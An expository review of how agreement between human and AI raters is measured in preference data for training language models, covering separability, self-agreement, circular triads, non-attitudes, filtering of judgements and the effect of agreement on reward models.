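How ties are treated can reverse a conclusion. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 19 AI judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses on overall preference and on 87 specific attributes. In cases where both judges being compared picked a side, they agreed more about the attributes than about overall preference. When abstentions counted as a third label, the judges agreed more about overall preference, with an average kappa of 0.491, compared with 0.425 for the attributes.

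### Separability: predicting which comparisons will be unstable

*Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024) proposes a measure called separability to help developers decide, before collecting any votes, which comparisons are worth paying for. Unlike the calculation above, separability accounts for variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. A language model usually writes a different answer each time, so a rater who prefers model A on one pair of answers may prefer model B on the next.

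To compute separability for a prompt, Ghosh and colleagues take five outputs from each model and use an automatic measure of text similarity, scaled from 0 to 1. The average similarity between one model's outputs and the other's is the cross-alignment. The average similarity among a single model's own outputs is its self-alignment. Then

separability = (the higher of the two self-alignments) − (cross-alignment)

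For example, if the self-alignments are 0.9 and 0.6 and the cross-alignment is 0.3, separability is 0.6. If the two models write nearly the same thing and the cross-alignment is 0.8, separability falls to 0.1. Only the higher self-alignment counts because one predictable model is enough to tell the two apart. In one high-separability case, the models summarised a news story about tourism in Ciudad Juárez. One wrote the same summary three times, word for word, while the other's summaries were longer and varied in the crime figures they included. In a low-separability case, both models summarised a chat about a French exam by reporting that Ursula got 93, and sometimes that Vaughn got 65.

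Ghosh and colleagues tested the measure with 30 crowdworkers. In each task, a worker read a news article or a dialogue and then compared five pairs of summaries of it. Every pair had one summary from each of the same two models, in random order, and the worker could declare no preference. There were four configurations:

| Models | Texts | Average separability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B | News articles | Low, about 0.2 |
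| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B | Dialogues | Medium |
| Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B | Dialogues | Medium |
| GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5-XXL | News articles | High, about 0.7 |

Three workers judged each of the 50 texts in each configuration, which gave 600 rating sets of five pairs each in total. A set scored 0 for consistency if the worker chose each model at least once. Otherwise its score was the share of the five votes that were not ties, so a worker who chose the same model all five times scored 1.

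On the 100 news articles, raters picked the same model in all five comparisons 46% of the time. Leaving ties aside, a rater choosing at random would do this about 6% of the time, and a rater with an 86% chance of favouring one model on each pair would do it about 47% of the time. The raters did tend to favour one model, but a single vote was an unreliable guide to which one.

Consistency rose with separability in all four configurations. At a separability of 0.2 or below, most rating sets included votes for both models, and at around 0.4 fewer than half did. The model pairing also mattered, since raters were more consistent on GPT-3.5 against FLAN-T5-XXL than on the other pairings even where separability was low. Three AI judges showed a broadly similar pattern, but they remained inconsistent when comparing Vicuna with Mistral even where separability was high.

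Ghosh and colleagues also tried using separability to weight votes in Elo, the rating system used to rank chess players. A vote counted for more than usual if separability was above 0.4 and for less if it was below. The gaps between the models' ratings narrowed, although this was a pilot with few votes.

The experiment measured each rater's consistency across different samples from the same two models. It did not measure agreement between raters, and Ghosh and colleagues expected that people might still disagree with each other where separability was high. Suppose one chatbot always answers the carpet question in numbered steps and another always writes a paragraph. If half the public always chose the steps and the other half always chose the paragraph, every rater would be perfectly consistent, but two random raters would agree only 50% of the time, and kappa would be 0. The experiment also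 did not measure whether a rater repeats a judgement on the same item. A rater who switches from one model to the other may have seen a worse summary the second time.

Similarity between texts is therefore an imperfect guide to agreement. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge pairs of machine translations of similar quality, and found no clear link between how similar the wording was and how well the translators agreed. When translators marked errors in two German translations side by side, alpha was 0.42 for systems with similar wording and 0.29 for systems whose wording differed more, the reverse of what one might expect. For translations from Chinese, the two values were almost the same. People can have no reason to prefer either of two texts that differ in many words, but they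 can also prefer one text because of a single wrong word in the other.

### Comparing scores on the same pairs

Agreement scores are still comparable if the pairs, the raters and the coding stay the same. The derivation supports this, because kappa is then an average of squared margins over a fixed set of pairs, so a different mix of pairs cannot explain a change. If a developer rewrites the instructions, asks the same pool of people about the same pairs, and sees kappa rise from 0.20 to 0.35, the margins have probably widened. But according to *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*, kappa's dependence on how common each label is limits comparisons between studies where this differs.

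But margins can widen for good or bad reasons. Clearer instructions might raise kappa by helping people notice a factual error they had missed, but telling everyone to prefer the longer response would also raise it. In both cases, the rise shows only that people's choices have moved closer together.

Holding the coding fixed is also hard in practice, as the translation study shows. The same three translators judged each pair in three formats: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in both side by side, and saying which was better. The researchers then reduced every judgement to one of the same three labels, which were first better, second better or tied.

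| Format | Alpha, Chinese to English | Alpha, English to German | Ties, Chinese to English | Ties, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Errors, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 | 16.6% | 11.5% |
| Which is better, side by side | 0.238 | 0.240 | 18.6% | 16.2% |

Song, Riley and colleagues conclude that seeing two translations together improves agreement. This is plausible, particularly for German, where alpha rose by half when translators marked errors side by side. But ties also became roughly twice as common, which changed both the expected and the observed agreement regardless of how well people could tell the translations apart. The other differences in alpha are small, and the one-at-a-time judgements were made a year before the others.

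The choice of raters can matter just as much. Vanbelle and colleagues give an example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. One obstetrician calls 12 recordings abnormal, while the others call 6 to 9 abnormal. Without that obstetrician, average agreement rises from 73% to 88% and kappa from 0.45 to 0.75. The estimates are also very uncertain with so few recordings, and the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.45 is 0.22 to 0.67. A similar study with three observers would need about 144 cases to estimate an agreement of 80% to within five percentage points. A change of a few hundredths in kappa on a small set of pairs may therefore be due to chance.

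Routine quality checks rarely meet these conditions, because a developer who tracks kappa monthly usually measures it on new pairs each time. As the models improve, their responses may become harder to choose between. If the typical split of opinion narrows from 84–16 to 77–23, kappa falls from 0.46 to 0.29 without any change in the raters. Giving current raters some of the old pairs again, with the same options and instructions, would help show whether the raters or the responses had changed.

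## When people disagree, is it error, taste or the lack of a preference?

If 70% of judgements favour response A and 30% favour response B, two people will agree 58% of the time on average, whether people waver or hold firm views. Suppose everyone in one group picks A with a probability of 0.7 each time, while in a second group 70% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. If everyone judges the pair again, people in the first group will repeat their earlier choice 58% of the time, and people in the second will always repeat it.

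Most real groups probably fall somewhere in between. If a person picks A with probability q, they repeat their choice with probability q² + (1 − q)². Averaging over everyone gives a simple result:

self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × the variance of q

Self-agreement is how often a rater gives the same judgement when shown the same item again. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with other raters measures how much people's leanings differ. This gap is zero in the first group and 42 percentage points in the second.

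### Asking the same person twice

Researchers rarely report self-agreement. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that did, over half of them about machine translation. None of the 56 treated inconsistency as more than a quality problem.

Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test. They took 50 items from each of four datasets, choosing items that the original annotators had disagreed about. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled all of them twice, two weeks apart.

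| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

Two people labelling the same item gave different labels about 33% of the time, and one person labelling the same item twice gave different labels about 26% of the time. So on these items, we would expect roughly three-quarters of the disagreement between people from individual inconsistency alone. A few careless workers can't explain this, since every worker repeated their own label between 67.5% and 81.5% of the time.

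Raters who change their answers aren't necessarily guessing, though. The first task had two labels, so a rater who, on each item, chose one label 85% of the time would have a self-agreement of about 74.4%. The largest gap was on whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers usually consider that task objective, but people's settled views seem to have differed most on it.

These were labelling tasks with deliberately difficult items, so the percentages may not carry over to preferences between AI responses. But Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the two kinds of agreement together would help to explain disagreement in general:

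| | People agree with each other | People disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree with themselves** | Straightforward item | Differing but stable perspectives |
| **People disagree with themselves** | Systematic errors, or a change in values | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor-quality work |

They tested this by asking two language researchers to mark items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The marks had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. The test therefore didn't support the scheme, but the marks were too unreliable to be strong evidence against it.

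A person's agreement with their own earlier answers can be close to chance even when they aren't answering at random. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the plot, then repeated the work five weeks to ten months later. Kappa between the expert's attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. In two of the myths, the expert had often used much the same sequence of labels, shifted by one step. The study covered only one reader and an unusual task.

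### Looking for contradictions without repeats

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a test that needs no repeats and checks for contradictions among one person's choices. Suppose a rater compares three answers to the carpet question, two at a time. They prefer the numbered steps to the paragraph, the paragraph to a one-line answer, and the one-line answer to the steps. No ranking fits all three choices, a pattern called a circular triad. Three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so a rater who chose by tossing a coin would produce a circular triad a quarter of the time.

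With more answers, the number of wins is enough to count the circles. Suppose the rater compares every pair among five answers:

| Answer | Wins | Sets of three in which it beats both others |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a safety warning | 4 | 6 |
| Numbered steps | 2 | 1 |
| Paragraph | 2 | 1 |
| One-line answer | 2 | 1 |
| Off-topic reply | 0 | 0 |

Five answers contain ten sets of three. If a set isn't circular, exactly one of its answers beats the other two. The last column adds up to nine, so the tenth set must be a circle. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence compares the number of circles (d) with the largest number possible:

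ζ = 1 − d / d_max

The maximum number of circles is (n³ − n) / 24 when the number of answers n is odd, and (n³ − 4n) / 24 when it is even. With five answers the maximum is 5, so one circle gives a ζ of 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Random choices among five answers would produce 2.5 circles on average and an average ζ of 0.5, so 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. For this reason, the function described in R Documentation's *circular*, for the statistical language R, reports the number of circles expected from random choice alongside ζ. According to Iida, researchers still use the 1940 test in sensory testing.

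The test can separate groups like the two at the start. If everyone had a 70% chance of following the same ranking on each of three pairs, 21% of their triads would be circular. People who always followed a fixed ranking would produce no circular triads, even if their rankings differed.

But a careful rater can also produce circles. The rater in the example might have preferred the steps for clarity, the paragraph for its warning about bleach and the one-line answer for speed, and might make the same three choices next month. The test also works only if one person compares every pair in a set separately. InstructGPT's contractors ranked the responses, which makes circles impossible, and Anthropic's crowdworkers saw only two replies at a time.

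Kendall and Babington Smith also devised a coefficient of agreement between judges, called u. Real Statistics' *Kendall’s coefficient of agreement u for paired comparisons* calculates it from a table of how many judges preferred each item to each other item. This table determines the share of judge pairs that made the same choice, and u is twice that share minus one, the same as kappa when chance agreement is one half. u alone therefore can't distinguish the two groups at the start, but it is more useful alongside ζ. If u is low but every judge's ζ is close to 1, each judge probably has a coherent ranking and the rankings differ. If both are low, the judges may be guessing, or the items may be too close to rank.

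### Answers from people who have no preference

Some disagreement may come from people who had no preference until someone asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that developers have neglected this possibility. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's preferences.) They want developers to check whether answers reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them.

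Their argument draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to policy questions had little relationship to their earlier answers to the same questions. He called such answers non-attitudes, meaning that people had no opinion but gave one anyway, perhaps to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference while answering. For example, they may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, or react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality".

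Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four classes. They illustrate the classes with 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In each case, the same person scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Class | What it means | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
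| Constructed preference | The person forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person was confused or not paying attention | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, in this case an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

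The counts don't show how common each class is in ordinary data. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these cases because the scores were inconsistent, which excluded anyone with a stable preference. They also sorted the cases by reading the content, and generally called an inconsistency a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a reasonable preference someone might have about the exchange. It is therefore unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk ended up in that class.

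Their estimates of how often people are inconsistent have problems too. In PRISM, people gave scores at least 15 points apart to 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%), with both scores in a pair coming from the same person. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses, so people may have had good reason to score the responses in the other 71 differently. An appendix reports a rate of 55% among 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

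The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and counted 240 of 673 comparisons (36%) as inconsistent by the same 15-point rule. But for four of the pairs, they expected one prompt to get a higher rating. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent comparisons were on those pairs and differed in the expected direction, so they were apparently sensible answers.

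The other three pairs are better evidence, because Ghafouri and colleagues considered the two prompts in each equivalent. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the whole group rated the first version about 15 points higher on average, so people may have noticed a difference in meaning that the researchers did not.

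The examples are good evidence that some people answer without a stable preference, but not that most do. Both datasets also use ratings of single items, and someone who is unsure whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 might still choose reliably between a good greeting and a rude one.

### The claim that 18.6% of harm labels change

The revised version of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper, retitled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, also reports that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. This result does not come from repeat judgements, so it does not show that those raters contradicted themselves when asked the same question again.

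For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A high ratio counted as inconsistency. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who sees little harm in asking how a school records grades, but a lot in asking for pupils' personal details, may get a high ratio because they distinguish between the two.

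They then simulated panels of five raters drawn from all raters, the more consistent half or the less consistent half. The majority verdict differed from that of the all-rater panels for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. The percentage may combine both comparisons, since their total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150 prompts, while 17 is 18.6% of only about 91.

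The simulation also removed half the raters, although the paper's discussion refers to removing "only the most inconsistent annotators". The more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Dropping the other half therefore removes many of the more lenient raters, which would change some verdicts even if those raters' opinions were perfectly stable. The result still shows that harm labels depend on who the raters are. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better model.

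### Disagreement as a difference in taste

Other researchers think much of the disagreement is legitimate. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. It says that, besides carelessness, labels may vary because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people really disagree, or more than one answer is correct.

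Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for these causes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two preference datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. People favoured different responses in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone's preference was slight at most. Three of the researchers then read 50 of these disagreements from each dataset and recorded one or more likely causes for each.

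| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
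| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Zhang and colleagues conclude that taste or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that these disagreements don't simply reflect a lack of preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, people on both sides considered their choice significantly better. But Zhang and colleagues don't report asking anyone to judge the same pair twice. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses. With or without settled tastes, two people could plausibly disagree because one response is much longer than the other. Someone might choose the long necklace answer when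 curious and the short one when busy. Ghafouri and colleagues would call that a constructed preference, and they too identified such preferences by reading the texts.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest treating disagreement differently depending on the type of task. Some tasks have an observable answer, such as how often a name appears in a document, and disagreement there is noise. Others, such as labelling images, have clear guidelines but some ambiguous items. In a third type, such as identifying sexist language, people must rely on their own experience and beliefs, so Kraus and Kroll expect disagreement to contain useful information and warn against removing it with strict instructions. In one study of television violence, coders using a detailed scheme agreed closely, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the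 same category as a crime drama.

In Kraus and Kroll's own case study, 80 people judged whether 50 questions to a chatbot called for an opinion or a value judgement, with about 16 judgements per question. Alpha was only 0.21, but the judgements on most questions leaned towards "yes", which was enough for Kraus and Kroll to choose the stricter of two filters. A low alpha can therefore coexist with a useful overall result. The questions were probably hard cases, because the two filters had disagreed on them. Kraus and Kroll removed six people who failed an attention check, but they did not ask anyone the same question twice, so the study does not show how much of the disagreement was stable.

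### What repeat judgements can and cannot settle

The most direct way to compare these explanations would be to have several people judge the same pairs of AI responses twice. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with others would show how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. None of the studies described here did this. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a smaller version for routine work, in which 5% to 8% of each person's items are repeats, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to detect someone answering at random but not to rank careful raters, because a rater whose true self-agreement is 75% would typically repeat anywhere from 11 to 18 of 20 choices.

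If people are asked again too soon, they may remember their first answer and repeat it, which inflates self-agreement. In two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, consistency declined as the interval grew, in one over minutes to days and in the other over a week to a month. Fading memory could explain this, but so could real changes of mind. For example, someone who has ruined a carpet with bleach since the first rating has good reason to prefer the answer with the warning the second time.

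Someone who always clicks on the left will also look perfectly consistent if the repeat shows the responses in the same positions, but will contradict every earlier choice if the positions are swapped.

High self-agreement doesn't rule out error, either. A rater who doesn't know that mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gas may choose the dangerous answer every time. Another may always take "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive when the developer meant informative. Repeating a comparison can't distinguish these raters from someone with a settled taste. To tell them apart, a developer has to check the facts in the responses or ask raters to explain their choices.

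## Does raising agreement make preference data better?

Raising agreement improves preference data if raters disagreed because they misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention. It may not help if the developer raises agreement by dropping the hard pairs, or by giving raters a rule that leaves no room for judgement.

### Agreement as a pilot test

Measuring agreement is most useful before the main data collection begins. Suppose a developer plans to collect 50,000 comparisons and first asks five people to judge the same 100 pairs. If they agree barely more often than chance, the developer would do well to find out why before paying for the rest. The instructions may not explain whether a longer answer is better, one rater may be clicking at random, or the page may be cutting off the end of long responses. The developer can't tell the cause from the agreement score, but can often find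 it by reading the disputed pairs and asking the raters for their reasons.

Including a few pairs with an obvious answer helps show whether raters are paying attention. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers rated model outputs in pairs, and some pairs included a response to a different prompt. Workers rated that response lower more than 97% of the time. If raters pass a check like this but disagree on the real pairs, inattention is probably not the main cause.

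Many teams set a minimum agreement score, but a low score is more useful as a reason to investigate than as grounds for rejecting the data. If opinion splits 80 to 20 on every pair, kappa will be about 0.36 even if everyone understands the task. A team that requires 0.67 can reach it only by choosing easier pairs or telling people what to prefer.

### Ratings or direct comparisons

Developers often assume that people agree more when they compare two responses than when they score each one separately. Two studies that tested this by having the same people judge the same items both ways got different results.

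Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data. Annotators from a graduate computer science course scored each reply from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, said which reply in each pair they preferred, if either. Two annotators judged each pair. To compare the two formats, the researchers treated the reply with the higher score as the preferred one.

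| | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Both people made the same choice | 54% | 59% |
| Same choice, or at least one had no preference | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The format made little difference to overall agreement, but it changed individual answers. The same person made the same choice in both formats only 60% of the time, barely more often than two different people agreed within one format. Only about a quarter of the items that caused large disagreements in one format also did so in the other.

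*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* found a clearer advantage for comparisons. Fifteen experts judged Chinese paintings on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 when they compared paintings directly and 0.306 when the researchers turned their ratings into comparisons. All five experts on a panel gave the same answer 42.4% of the time with direct comparisons and 28.7% with ratings. Some of this gap may come from ties, because a five-point scale can't separate two paintings with the same score. The experts also did the ratings first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them.

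The study also has some evidence beyond agreement. The experts had discussed which paintings were of high, medium and low quality. Rankings from direct comparisons put sets of three paintings, one from each tier, in the right order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for rankings from ratings. The tiers were expert opinions, but matching them is still a better sign of data quality than a higher kappa. The improvement took much more expert time, with 108 hours for the comparisons compared with 7 for the ratings.

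The instructions may explain why the two studies differ. The painting experts had a detailed guide to each aspect, while Dsouza and Kovatchev kept their instructions general so that people could interpret "quality" in their own way.

### A new interface

Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, tried to make comparing summaries easier. They interviewed six trained annotators about problems with their existing software, then built a version that had more readable text and let annotators click a word to highlight it throughout the article and summaries. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46 with the new version.

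The drop in kappa doesn't show that the new interface was worse. The old task was to pick the best of five summaries, while the new one was to rank as many of the top summaries as the annotator wished, which is harder. The annotators had also used the old software for six months and had never used the new software. Kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, which suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the drop.

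All six annotators said that highlighting was useful, but one of them never used it, so their opinions didn't settle the matter either. The software's record of how often people changed their top choice before submitting it was more informative. Gooding and colleagues found that these changes were significantly related to agreement, so a developer could use them to spot difficult items even with only one annotator per item.

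### Narrower questions

Another approach is to split one broad judgement into several narrow ones. In *Safe RLHF*, people agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they judged which response was better overall.

Narrower questions don't always bring agreement up to the usual cut-offs, though. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, wanted guidelines for judging reading-comprehension questions, most of them written by people. They split the quality of the language into grammar, comprehensibility and fluency, and added a fourth criterion for whether the paragraph answered the question. After three pilot rounds, each followed by clearer descriptions and more examples, seven people judged ten questions. Agreement was below 0.67 on every criterion and as low as 0.11 on one. Ten questions are too few for a precise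 estimate, but the discussions afterwards revealed why people had disagreed:

| Source of disagreement | Example |
|---|---|
| Style and taste | Some British annotators found "in what city" awkward and preferred "in which city" |
| Background knowledge | A garbled question about Time Lords made sense only to people who knew *Doctor Who* |
| Personal assumptions | "Which team finished the regular season?" seemed meaningless to people who assumed that every team finishes |
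| Common-sense inference | The paragraph said where a book was printed, and the question asked where it was published |
| Attention to detail | Some people missed that a question referred to the Palace of Four "Windows" instead of "Winds" |

Amidei and colleagues consider all five a natural part of how people use language. This is convincing for taste, but missing the word "Windows" is a mistake, and a rule about how much to infer could settle the printed book case.

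Amidei and colleagues mainly warn that forcing people to agree can reward less natural language. If annotators were told that "which" is correct and "what" is wrong, agreement would rise, and developers would have a reason to build systems that avoid a phrase many people use. The researchers didn't test this by training a system. They suggest setting an upper limit for agreement as well as a lower one, because a very high score may mean the task is too restrictive.

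Two earlier studies they describe show how a high score can arise. In one, merging the dictionary senses of 53 nouns, from an average of 7.6 per noun to 4, raised kappa from 0.463 to 0.862, but the labels then recorded less about what each word meant. In the other, three annotators discussed their criteria over three rounds and reached a score of 0.94 on one criterion. Amidei and colleagues point out that a different group might have agreed on different answers after its discussions.

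### Correlation alongside agreement

*Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) surveyed 135 papers in which people judged computer-generated text. Only 24 (18%) reported agreement, and nine of those used an unsuitable statistic. Average agreement was 0.62 for Krippendorff's alpha and 0.53 for Fleiss' kappa, so most of the data would fail Krippendorff's test.

Their proposal is to report correlation as well. Suppose Meg scores three captions 1, 2 and 3, while Owen scores them 2, 3 and 4. They never give the same score, but they put the captions in the same order. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, the correlation coefficient that Amidei and colleagues used, measures this:

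γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of items that the two raters put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Pairs don't count if either rater gave both items the same score. Meg and Owen have a gamma of 1.

Similarly, three experts in Flickr-8k rated from 1 to 4 how well 5,822 sentences described images. Kappa was 0.52, but gamma was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second consistently gave higher scores than the first, and the third higher than the second. The data are unusable by Krippendorff's standard, although the experts agreed almost completely on which descriptions were better.

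Correlation ignores constant differences between raters. A developer who keeps only captions that score 3 or more would keep one caption using Meg's scores and two using Owen's. Krippendorff objected to correlation for this reason, arguing that reliability requires raters to give the same values, not just values that rise and fall together.

Gamma can also be high when agreement is low, because it leaves out ties. Suppose Meg passes one answer out of ten, and Owen passes nine, including Meg's. They agree on only two answers and kappa is 0.02, but gamma is 1.

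Correlation is therefore more useful for ratings than for preferences. A constant difference between a strict rater and a lenient one often disappears when they compare two responses directly, because both can choose the same winner. If two people choose different winners, they disagree about the order, and correlation will be low too.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Neither agreement nor correlation can reveal an error that most raters share. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check outputs for ten kinds of error. Agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer. Despite these respectable scores, the answers were biased. For example, workers reported more factual errors in outputs placed under the wrong prompt, even though the prompt doesn't change an output's accuracy. Their bad impression of the whole output had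 probably affected their answers to the narrower questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either confidently or cautiously and hid this instruction from the crowdworkers who rated the outputs. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more when the output sounded confident. The crowdworkers thought cautious outputs contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

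Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks were not a perfect reference. The agreement scores also come from the first experiment, so they don't show how closely people agreed about the confident outputs. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones make different mistakes, but the problem doesn't depend on a particular model. If four out of five raters trust a confident false statement, agreement will be fairly high, even though the fifth rater may be the only one who checked it.

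### Discarding the judgements that don't fit

The quickest way to raise agreement is to remove disagreement from the data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) did this in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements and rounded their average to get an overall preference. They dropped pairs whose three judgements were more than two points apart (10% of pairs) and pairs with an overall preference of 0 (another 22%).

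| Data | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All judgements | 0.489 |
| Three most similar judgements, without widely spread pairs | 0.843 |
| Also without pairs whose overall preference is 0 | 0.878 |

This rule can hide a real division of opinion. If five people answer −2, −2, −2, 3 and 3, the three most similar judgements are identical, so the raters look unanimous even though two of them thought the other response was much better.

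The rule would also produce a high kappa from random answers. If three people each picked one of the six options at random, a quarter of the pairs would survive the filter, and in all of those the three people would favour the same response. Weighted kappa for these pairs would be 0.77 or 0.86, depending on whether the gap between −1 and 1 counts as one step or two. The real raters were clearly not guessing, since their kappa was 0.489 before filtering and roughly 70% of their pairs survived. The kappa of 0.878 after filtering adds very little to that evidence.

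Dsouza and Kovatchev also tried removing items with large disagreements. For direct comparisons, weighted kappa, which accounts for the strength of each preference, rose from 0.43 to 0.72, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. But the share of choices that people repeated across the two formats rose only from 60% to 62%. People disagreed about mostly different items in the two formats, so a filter based on the ratings would have removed mostly different items.

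A better check is to ask people for new judgements after filtering. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that uses two reward models, models trained on preference data to score responses. The filter keeps a label if both models score the preferred response higher, and otherwise reverses it. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals, so most of the reversed labels were probably mistakes. With one of the weaker reward models as the filter, the figures were only 69% and 57%.

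### Do reward models learn more from data with higher agreement?

The most direct test is to train reward models on data with different levels of agreement and compare them. Few researchers have done this, and their results are mixed.

Wang and colleagues found that their filter improved scores on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each have a designated better response. The model trained on fully filtered data scored 93.7. The score fell to 92.7 when they put back the pairs with widely spread judgements, and to 92.3 when they also used every judgement instead of the three most similar. They did not report a separate test of dropping the 22% of pairs with an overall preference of 0.

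These differences are small. Removing 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench also lowered the score by 0.4, although losing the overlap may explain some of that. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, which makes small gaps harder to interpret. Every RewardBench task has one designated answer, so failing to reflect divided opinion doesn't lower a model's score.

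*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested more extreme differences. The researchers trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons of summaries from OpenAI's earlier data. One set had the highest agreement, one the lowest and one a balanced range, and the fourth was a random sample. The model trained on the balanced range predicted people's choices best, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The researchers also measured how well each model's scores correlated with expert ratings of other summaries:

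| Training data | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

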